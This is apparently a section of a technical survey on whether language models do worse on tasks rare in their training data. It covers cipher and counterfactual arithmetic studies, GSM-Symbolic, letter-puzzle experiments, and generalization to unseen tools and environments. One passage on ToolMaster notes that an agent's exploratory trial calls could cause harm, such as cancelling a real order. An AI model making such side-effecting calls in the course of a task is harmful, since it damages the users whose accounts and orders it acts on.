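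Reflection covers part of this gap in other ways. It removed SFT conversations in which the model guessed at live data or the output of a tool it did not have, instead of admitting that it could not know. It also trained Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer from memory. But those questions involve no tools, so they give Beam no direct practice in reporting tool failures.

Some training pipelines also exclude ambiguous requests. Reflection and KwaiKAT remove coding tasks with unclear descriptions, because a test might reject a solution based on a reasonable interpretation. In one of the *K2-Horizon* pipelines, a request must contain every name, date and identifier that the agent will need. An agent trained only on such requests would get no practice asking for missing details, such as a customer's order number. Conversations with simulated users provide that practice. In Beam's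 multi-turn tasks, some simulated users give certain details only when the model asks for them.

Filters can also remove too many mistakes from trajectories. To enter Beam's SFT data for general tool use, a trajectory had to call only known tools with valid arguments, and Reflection's graders rejected trajectories with useless or repeated calls. The remaining examples don't show how to read the error from a malformed call and correct it, so the model has to learn that through RL.

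KwaiKAT's software deliberately reintroduces problems such as missing dependencies, failed commands, cut-off output and noisy logs into the training environments. The team also turns attempts that nearly succeeded into usable training data. On tasks that the model had never solved, hints about what to inspect raised the success rate to about 20%. The pipeline then generates a new trajectory that reaches the same fix without the hint, so that the training data don't include help that the model wouldn't have in use.

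### Tool use in pretraining and mid-training text

Thin coverage of tool use in post-training might matter less if the trillions of tokens used in pretraining already contained plenty of it. Beam's pretraining mixture was 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and technical text, 5% web pages in other languages and under 1% other material. The breakdown has no category for tool calls or trajectories, but they could still be present, because shell sessions, API manuals and programs that call other programs would be counted as code or web pages. Measuring how much tool use the corpus contains would require searching it for calls followed by results. Singhal and colleagues judge that pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions. This is plausible, but it concerns complete interactions, not text about tools.

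A long agent session in the corpus might not fit in one training window. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096 tokens, and then on 60 billion tokens in windows of 32,000. Beam's windows were 16,384 tokens long. By comparison, Reflection allowed trajectories of up to 64,000 tokens when it turned successful attempts at its general tool-use tasks into SFT examples. A model can learn what a single call looks like from a short window, but not how a result at the start of a long session affects a decision near the end.

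Developers now fill some of this gap during mid-training. About 45% of Beam's first mid-training stage covered coding skills, including terminal use. Some of this material shows multi-step work on a repository, such as inspecting files, finding where code uses a function and then making edits. Reflection also rewrote code changes from GitHub as Bash commands to teach the model to produce edits as actions. The *K2-Horizon* pipelines add single-turn and multi-turn tool-use trajectories during mid-training, partly because real agent data are scarce.

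Experiments that start from a published model, as Chen and colleagues' did, are harder to interpret if the developer had already mid-trained the model on thousands of MCP tools, because that training data may have included some of the tools the experiment treats as new.

### Did models learn in isolation?

Pretraining text contains many examples of people collaborating. In forums, mailing lists, chat logs and code reviews, people ask for help, disagree, divide up work and correct each other. DeepSeek alone mined millions of pairs of problem reports and proposed fixes from GitHub, many of which would have come with discussion. Some people claim that language models are pretrained in isolation and have never been exposed to multi-party interaction, but this confuses the training process with the text. Nobody responds to the model's predictions during pretraining, but the claim is false about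 the content.

A weaker version has more to it, because group text lacks several things that a working agent needs. One is private information. Suppose a reviewer comments that a change will fail on Windows. The reviewer may have just run the code on a Windows machine, but the thread contains only the comment. Let m_k be the k-th message and z whatever its writer privately knew. From the thread alone, a model learns to predict

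$$p(m_k \mid m_{<k}) = \sum_z p(z \mid m_{<k})\, p(m_k \mid m_{<k}, z)$$

The sum averages over everything the writer might have known, and it gives a good idea of what reviewers tend to write next. An agent in a team, however, knows its own z, such as the test result it has just seen, and must decide what to tell the others. The last factor in the formula describes that choice, but a public thread rarely reveals it. Private information is scarce in pretraining text but not absent, since some text, such as novels that report what each character thinks, does include it.

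A model trained to predict human conversations isn't trained on the consequences of its own replies. If it predicts a rude or mistaken reply, the next message in the thread still answers what the human actually wrote, even if the model's reply would have ended the conversation or sent a colleague off to do the wrong job. Roles are often unclear too, because regular participants know who can approve a change without anyone writing it down. Most of the speakers in older text are people, and another model may misread a signal or agree too readily in ways that human conversations don't show.

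Later processing removes some of the group structure in the text. For Beam's terminal data, Reflection kept community threads with accepted answers and rewrote each one as a standalone question, without its personal and site-specific context. KwaiKAT replaces the original problem reports with clear specifications and deletes the repository's history. These steps make better tasks for a single agent, but they also discard the false starts, objections and negotiations through which the group reached its answer. The raw threads may still be in the pretraining data, but the model learns to act from the cleaned versions.

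Post-training often includes a second party with private information. The simulated users in the Beam, Kimi K2 and *K2-Horizon* data are mostly language models, so a model trained with them has already talked to another model. In the *K2-Horizon* data, the simulated user sees only the agent's final replies and none of its tool calls, much as a real customer would. But these simulated users only make requests and answer questions. They don't write half the code or challenge the agent's plan.

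Some training also includes subagents. KwaiKAT reports that production harnesses can split one session into several training samples when they hand work to subagents. Moonshot trained the lead agent of Agent Swarm, a system introduced in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), to divide tasks among subagents, and reports that this agent ran more of them in parallel as RL went on. The premise that data is thin is most plausible for partners that are equals with their own goals, such as another company's purchasing agent, which simulated customers and subagents are not. Developers' published counts are weak evidence on this point because they seldom sort tasks by type of partner.

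## Evidence that language models do worse on what their training data rarely contain

The second premise of the coverage hypothesis is that models do worse on tasks that are rare in their training data. The clearest evidence comes from ciphers, arithmetic and school mathematics, where researchers can make a task much rarer without making it much harder. Early experiments of this kind found very large gaps in performance between common and rare versions of a task. Later models have closed many of these gaps, so the premise now has to be stated more carefully than it did in 2023.

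### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". All 25 possible shifts require the same procedure, but people use some much more than others. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums conventionally use 13.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They counted the shifts used in C4, a public collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. They then asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift, with prompts that named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 got 82% of the sentences right at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and at least half at 13, but only 2% at 2 and under 3% at each of the other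 shifts. Its mistakes could be fluent. At a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 could join the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time, although the correct answers were the same in both tests. It correctly applied (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, in 33% of cases, but (7/5)x + 31 in none. GPT-4 was also tested on four versions of Pig Latin that differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. Its accuracy ranged from 23% to 42% and was higher for versions that appeared more often in a large text collection.

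GPT-4's performance did not exactly match how common each shift was in C4. A shift of 13 was by far the most common, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents. Counts from public text are therefore only a rough guide to a commercial model's training data.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how rare the correct answer was. When it had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time if it was an improbable one, even though the task was equally familiar in both cases. GPT-4 was partly relying on what text usually looks like, which leads to errors when the correct answer is unusual.

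Writing out the intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, reduces these errors. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), prompting models to decode one letter at a time made them considerably more accurate, though they still made mistakes. OpenAI then trained o1 with RL to reason this way before every answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the earlier tests on o1-preview. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, and did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared.

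That result alone would count against the premise, but when a model scores close to 100% on both versions of a task, the test can't show whether one is harder for it. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks more difficult. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers with improbable answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right. Its cipher accuracy still varied from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

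These figures are two years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Extra reasoning removed the gap on easy tasks, but the gap came back on harder ones, and this pattern is more likely to last than the exact figures.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and changed one of the usual assumptions in each. For example, list positions in Python started at 1 instead of 0, and the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares. The simplest task was two-digit addition in other number bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 5 + 6 is written as 12, meaning one nine and two units. The procedure for adding and carrying is otherwise the same as in base 10.

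A model might fail such a test because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier comprehension check. For addition, the model had to name the number that comes right after a given one.

| GPT-4 on two-digit addition (% correct) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
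| Working step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Working step by step, after 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood the base but still got the sum wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are relatively common, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10, so how common a base was mattered more than how close it was to base 10. Similarity also mattered in a test on guitar chords, where accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. The exception was drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, where GPT-4 did better than on any other altered tuning.

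Worked examples in a prompt can make up for much of what the training data lack, at least for a procedure as simple as addition. With 16 examples and no further training, accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, and the gap with base 10 shrank from about 60 points to under 12 (last row of the table).

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra symbol. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 23%. They also accept that the training data probably contained some arithmetic in these bases, so the test covers tasks that are rare in the data rather than absent from it. They reject the dichotomy in their title because models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the changed version too, so some of the skill carried over.

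More recent models at least use the right methods for these sums. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt on reasoning models, and its examples show them adding 66 and 50 in base 7 by carrying at seven, and also by converting the numbers to base 10. The examples don't show how often the models get the right answer.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a related test. When the rules in a problem contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Both models tended to go back to the facts they remembered, so some of this drop comes from the conflict with those facts rather than from the rarity of such rules in the training data.

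The largest models also make mistakes when assumptions are altered. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended questions about how the world would differ if something had been otherwise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect. Following consequences through several interacting mechanisms, as these questions require, is difficult in itself, so the errors are weaker evidence about the effect of rarity than the failures in base 9.

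### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems, so widely available that a model may have trained on the test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The steps to the answer stay the same, so a model that had learned to solve the problems should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

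They also made some versions with extra conditions and others with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of the latter, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the ones he picks on Sunday are smaller than average. The model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

| Model (% correct) | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
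|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the 25 models they tested could not reason logically and were instead reproducing steps from their training data. The drop from the first column to the second only weakly supports this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. The drop was statistically significant for only eight models, and for five of those it was no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts tested.

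The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this difference explained about half of the remaining significant drops. Larger numbers are harder to calculate with and also rarer in text, so correcting for them may remove some of the effect of rarity along with the effect of difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the test that earlier critics preferred.

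The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. With it, o1-preview scored about 15 points lower than with the new names and numbers alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems usually contain only the information needed, which would teach a model to use every number it is given. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on problems with irrelevant clauses. They did put eight such problems in the prompt, with solutions that ignored the clause, but this made no difference to Llama-3-8B and slightly lowered a Phi-3 model's score. In base 9, by contrast, worked examples had helped GPT-4 a lot.

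In another experiment, they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added condition. This made it slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added conditions.

The original test, GSM8K, has since become too easy to be informative. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025), o3, GPT-5-chat and Kimi K2 all scored above 96% on it. Changing the names and numbers in the questions already made almost no difference to GPT-4o in 2024. High scores on the original questions do not show how the newer models would handle the kiwi question, which includes an irrelevant detail.

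### Models trained from scratch on letter puzzles

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to guess what was in the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* removes the guesswork. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on nothing but letter puzzles. The puzzles use two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each training example applies two operations in turn and writes out the intermediate result, as in

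A P P L → N C C Y → C C Y N

Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form, then tested them on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end and then do the same to the new first letter. The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on pairs from training, but only 0.01% of the time on the new pair. On the new pair, they wrote the correct intermediate result and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they continued as they would have for the most similar pair in training.

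A second test had the opposite outcome. Models that had learned only to change the letters and then move the first one were asked to do these operations in reverse order. They kept to the order they had learned, so their steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Anyone checking only the answers would have concluded that the models could follow the new instruction.

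Length mattered just as much. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on chains with a given number of steps failed on chains with a different number. How much format changes hurt performance depended on how many stray tokens the researchers introduced and where. Inserting a token hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations hurt it more than changes to the surrounding instructions.

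Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a model can do on test data than on training data:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R_test is the expected error on the test distribution, R̂_train is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error. Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It guarantees good performance on data close to the training data, but it does not imply bad performance on data far from them. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, so the bound allows any error from 0 to B, and the evidence that models fail on such data has to come from the experiments.

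Zhao and colleagues also repaired the failures easily by training the models further on data that included the missing kind of puzzle. The models generally learned it quickly when it made up about 0.015% of that data. For these puzzles, whether the training data contained any examples mattered more than whether examples were rare or common.

### From small models to large ones

To see whether the results hold for larger models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of puzzle and found similar trends. Both models had answered the puzzles at random before this training, so they learned the notation from the same narrow examples as the small models. The experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can leave a large model with a narrow skill, but not how well a large model can use what it learned in pretraining.

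There is good reason to expect large models to generalize better than the small ones. A model trained on only two operations, in three of their four arrangements, has little evidence that operations can be applied in any order. Ordinary text and code contain a vast number of operations in many orders, and a model that learns the general rule will predict such text better. o1-preview also formed second-letter acronyms almost perfectly, which would be hard to explain if large models were as limited as the small ones. It still did worse on the rare versions of hard tasks, so the effect is in the same direction in large models, but without the small models' near-total failure.

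What counts as rare is also less clear for a large model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that a request can be familiar from one training stage but not from another. A coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but none of the SFT examples. If the model then fails, it probably has the knowledge but has not learned to apply it to such requests, so more pretraining text would be the wrong remedy.

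Wang and colleagues also argue that adjusting a model cannot give it a fact absent from both its training data and the data used to adjust it, such as the contents of a private document. This is surely right, and the premise holds without exception for such facts. Procedures are different, because a model can work out how to add in base 9 from a description of base 9.

### Consistency and invention in 2026

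Current models rarely fail simple text questions outright, so newer tests measure how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The five averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

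Chance could explain the lower figure even if unfamiliar wording had no effect. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time, even if all five were the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. The exam is good evidence that strong models are still unreliable on easy questions, but much weaker evidence that rarity in the training data is the reason.

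Epoch AI, a research group, tested a far harder kind of novelty in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better.

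Part of this must be a direct effect of training data, since reproducing an idea is easier than coming up with it. But the newer models may also be better at research in general, and the comparison cannot separate the two advantages. Knowing of the method was also not enough for them to solve the task fully.

### Proofs that no training data contained

Events in 2026 have shown that language models can go beyond their training data, contrary to the stronger claim, made by some writers, that they cannot do so at all. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, then a famous open problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof's construction as completely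 new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In December, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of Google DeepMind's agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s.

No training set contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. The models no doubt used many known techniques, as human mathematicians do. A defender of the strong claim could argue that they only combined those techniques, but the small models could not make new combinations in their letter puzzles, and a limit that allows a proof of the Riemann hypothesis restricts models very little.

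The proofs are weaker evidence against the claim that models are *less reliable* on rare tasks. A conjecture needs only one successful proof, however many attempts fail first, and a proof checker or an expert can reject the failures. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that success is harder to verify in much of research. Someone who relies on a model for daily work needs it to succeed nearly every time, often with nothing to catch its mistakes.

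When two tasks are equally difficult, a model will usually be less reliable on the one that was rarer in its training data, provided both are hard enough for it to make mistakes. Better reasoning narrows the gap, and a few examples in the prompt can too. The best evidence for this tendency comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, because the recent tests do not compare common and rare tasks of matched difficulty. The size of the gap for today's best models is still unknown.

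## Tools and environments the model was not trained on

A model that reads schemas well might be able to use a tool it wasn't trained on, because the tool comes with a schema. Developers rely on this whenever they connect a model to their own software. In experiments with small open models, training carried over to new tools, but how much depended heavily on how varied the training data was. Narrow training sometimes made a model worse at using other tools.

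### Widening the tool pool

Chen and colleagues tested this with DIVE, their dataset of 373 tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 48,000 trajectories from a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. They then ran RL on 3,200 further tasks that the fine-tuned model had solved one to five times in eight attempts.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested three other models built on the same Qwen3-8B but trained on different data. WebExplorer-8B specialises in web research and SWE-Dev-8B in software repair, while EnvScaler-8B was trained on general tool use in simulated environments. The table shows success rates on five of the nine benchmarks they class as out-of-distribution (OOD). Toolathlon, the broadest, draws on 604 tools from 32 applications.

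| Model (% of tasks solved) | GAIA | Finance Agent | MedAgentBench | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 22.4 | 2.0 | 38.4 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 50.0 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| SWE-Dev-8B | 23.2 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 25.8 | 14.0 | 56.6 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| DIVE, after SFT | 49.3 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 13.2 | 4.7 |
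| DIVE, after SFT and RL | 61.2 | 34.0 | 57.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |

The DIVE model gained an average of 16.2 points across all nine benchmarks from SFT alone, and 22.2 points from SFT and RL together. It beat the web research specialist at web research and came close to the software specialist at software repair. But it failed more than nine in ten Toolathlon tasks.

The web research specialist more than doubled its score on GAIA's research questions but lost over 20 points on MedAgentBench, where the software specialist lost even more. Across the four benchmarks with specialised tools, the web research specialist averaged 5.8 points below the model it started from, but without MedAgentBench the difference would be under one point. MedAgentBench expects raw web requests instead of JSON function calls, so the two specialists may have lost flexibility about call formats more than the ability to learn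 a new tool.

To separate the effect of data variety from that of data quantity, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on several smaller or narrower datasets, without RL. The averages below are calculated from their published scores and weight the nine benchmarks equally. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averages 13.8.

| Training data | Trajectories | Tools | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
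| Web research | 12,000 | 2 | 20.0 |
| Web research | 48,000 | 2 | 21.5 |
| Finance | 12,000 | 174 | 20.1 |
| Finance | 48,000 | 174 | 25.1 |
| Finance, medicine, biology and academic research | 12,000 | 373 | 28.1 |
| Finance, medicine, biology and academic research | 48,000 | 373 | 30.1 |

Increasing the web research data from 12,000 to 48,000 trajectories added 1.5 points, while keeping the total at 12,000 but spreading it over four subjects added 8. The model trained on the 12,000 varied trajectories did at least as well as the one trained on 48,000 web research trajectories on every benchmark, including the ones that test web research.

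More data did help when it added some variety. The larger finance set offered many new selections from the same pool of tools, and it raised the average by 5 points. When the data covered all four subjects, quadrupling it added only 2 points on average but raised the Finance Agent score from 18 to 27.

Every run lasted 300 steps, and the main run used 64 examples per step, for a total of 19,200 examples. If the software did not pack several trajectories into each example, a model with 48,000 trajectories available was trained on fewer than half of them. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of quadrupling the number of trajectories, though the comparison between narrow and varied sets of 12,000 would still be valid.

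Chen and colleagues also conclude that RL amplifies the benefit of variety, but their evidence is weak. RL added 4.6 points on average after training on one subject, 3.5 after two, 4.4 after three and 5.6 after four. It added 6.5 after training on finance alone, which is more than it added after training on four subjects.

### Breadth or closeness to the test

Each subject added to the training data brings new tools, but it may also make the data more similar to one of the benchmarks. A model that has practised with stock prices and company accounts is better prepared for the Finance Agent questions, even if the tools there have other names. The gains could therefore come from the greater variety of the training data, from its similarity to the benchmark, or from both.

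Chen and colleagues trained models on every combination of the four subjects, which makes it possible to see what happens when one is missing. These are the scores after SFT and RL:

| Subject left out | Finance Agent | MedAgentBench | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 57.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Finance | 18.0 | 53.9 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Medicine | 30.0 | 55.7 | 17.2 | 6.5 |
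| Biology | 28.0 | 54.8 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Academic research | 32.0 | 56.6 | 18.0 | 6.2 |

For finance, training on data close to the benchmark's subject clearly matters. Leaving out the finance data lowers the Finance Agent score by 16 points, while leaving out any other subject lowers it by 2 to 6. Lost breadth can't be the main reason, even though finance supplies the most tools, because removing it lowers the other three benchmarks by only 3 or 4 points. Breadth still helped, since a model trained without finance data scored 18, up from 2 at the start.

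MedAgentBench, the medical benchmark, shows no such dependence. Leaving medicine out of the training data lowers performance on it less than leaving out finance, though differences this small may be noise. Perhaps the benchmark is hard mainly because of its interface, which none of the training data resemble, and medical knowledge helps little.

SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon match none of the four subjects, so similar subject matter cannot explain the gains on them. The training also gave the model practice at persisting through dozens of tool calls and checking its answer against what it found. That practice would help on almost any long task, so some of the gains may not be specific to tool use.

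### Memorised choices

An earlier approach, *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025), tried to teach the choice of tool directly. It started from 800 requests that each needed one tool, and used GPT-4o to invent weaker versions of those tools. For a question about the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines, a weaker tool might list ten restaurants without the cuisines. GPT-4o then wrote more requests that suited the weaker tools.

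The supervised fine-tuning data paired the same request with different toolsets. The model had to answer by itself when no tool was useful, use the weak tool when it was the only one available, and prefer the strong tool when both were available. It also had to rank the tools before calling one.

Llama-3.1-8B picked the right tool 40.5% of the time before training, 48.1% after SFT on the original 800 examples, and 90.2% after the full GenTool training. GPT-4o picked the right tool 75.9% of the time. Mistral-7B fell from 45.3% to 18.3% after SFT on the original examples, another case in which training on narrow data hurt performance, but it reached 80.3% with GenTool.

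He and colleagues also trained models with only one example from each contrasting pair. Compared with this version, or whichever baseline was strongest, the full training helped most on requests that had appeared in training with a different toolset. For these, it improved tool choice by 18 points when the right tool was new and 34 points when it was familiar. For new requests, the improvement was only about 3 points. The contrasting pairs seem mainly to have stopped the model from tying a particular request to a particular answer, which is useful but much narrower than learning to judge unfamiliar tools.

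Training on examples close to the test did not make up for a lack of these contrasts. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the tools and queries most relevant to the test, it chose correctly 17.1% of the time, well below the untrained model's rate. They infer that the models were memorising tools without understanding them, but the relevant examples were also a smaller set than the full data, so quantity may have played a part. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, and each needed only a single call, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real company's tools.

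### A pull towards familiar tools

A model that reads every schema may still favour tools that resemble those it was trained on. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, tested for this bias in a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from ordinary solutions. They sorted new tools into three groups by how similar their descriptions were to those of the training tools, then picked 330 questions that needed tools from all three groups. The model called tools from the most similar group more often than the others.

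ToolMaster trains a model to try out tools before using them to solve a task. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes trajectories that first call the tools with sample inputs, then solve the task, correcting mistakes along the way. The student model learns to imitate these trajectories and then trains with RL. ToolMaster models called tools from the three groups about equally often, and they improved most on questions with unfamiliar tools.

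Gao and colleagues tested the models on two sets of tools outside the training data. One is a film database, and the other is ToolHop, where answering a question requires using several tools in succession.

| Model (%) | Film database | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on a teacher's solutions | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 |
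| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on a teacher's solutions | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster | 82.0 | 45.0 |

The newer Qwen3-8B gained much less than Qwen2.5-7B. Before this training, it already scored higher on ToolHop than the older model did after it. ToolMaster's advantage over ordinary SFT on ToolHop also shrank, from 10 points to just over 1.

The effect of trying the tools first is clearest on a benchmark close to the training data, where ToolMaster solved 66.4% of tasks and a version that skipped the trials and learned only from finished solutions solved 61.5%. Trial calls supply some of the knowledge that the training data lack, when the model needs it. They also take time, and Gao and colleagues warn that they can do damage. A trial call to a weather tool is harmless, but one to an order-cancelling tool could cancel a real order.

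### Tools grouped by application

Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to how a model represents tools internally. They found that after RL, the model's representations grouped calls by app rather than by function. With such representations, learning to search in one shop's app would do little to help the model search in another's.

The experiments mainly used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for activities such as shopping, music and messaging. Its 90 training tasks never involve Amazon or Gmail, while 417 test tasks need at least one of these two apps and 168 need neither. On the tasks with unseen apps, a model trained with GRPO made 31.6 calls on average, and a language model classified 12.8 of them as unproductive. When asked to buy a pair of earphones with the cheaper form of gift wrapping, the GRPO-trained model found the right prices but spent its remaining turns on browsing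 history, product reviews and old orders, and never checked out.

ToolCompass, their method, adds a second goal to training. It sorts tools by function and keeps a typical direction μ_k, in the space of internal representations, for each function k. If z is the direction of a particular call, the probability that the call has function k is

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mu_k^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)}$$

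where τ sets how sharply the probability favours the nearest direction. Training raises this probability for the correct function, which pulls calls with the same function together across apps, and a further term pushes different functions apart. With ToolCompass, the model made 26.5 calls on the unseen-app tasks, only 4.1 of them unproductive.

Success rates rose as well, but on familiar apps about as much as on new ones:

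| Qwen3.5 model, AppWorld (% of tasks solved) | Seen apps only | Amazon or Gmail needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| 4B, GRPO with ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| 4B, rewarded for matching reference calls | 69.0 | 54.0 |
| 9B, GRPO | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| 9B, GRPO with ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 |

The method therefore improves the agent in general, and nothing in the table suggests that it removes an obstacle specific to new tools. In another test, Fang and colleagues kept three whole functions out of training, and ToolCompass still raised the score on tasks that needed them from 56.7 to 60.4. That gain can't be explained entirely by the new tools having functions similar to those of the training tools.

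Better evidence for their account comes from a simpler method that only trained the 4-billion-parameter model to label each call with its function. This raised success by almost 11 points on seen apps but by only half a point on unseen apps. Learning to label calls was apparently not enough to help much on unseen apps, and the arrangement of the representations made a difference.

The third row of the table, MatchTIR, supports Gao and colleagues' view of trial calls. MatchTIR rewards the model for making the same calls as a reference solution. It made the model more successful with familiar apps but slightly less successful with new ones, where it made far fewer exploratory calls. A model that has learned to skip exploratory calls does well only when it already knows which calls to make.

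### Training in one environment and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changed the whole environment at once. They used five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA has questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in the game Minecraft, ALFWorld has household chores, and BabyAI is a grid of rooms and objects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment and then tested them in all five. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the training environment's own score in bold:

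| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
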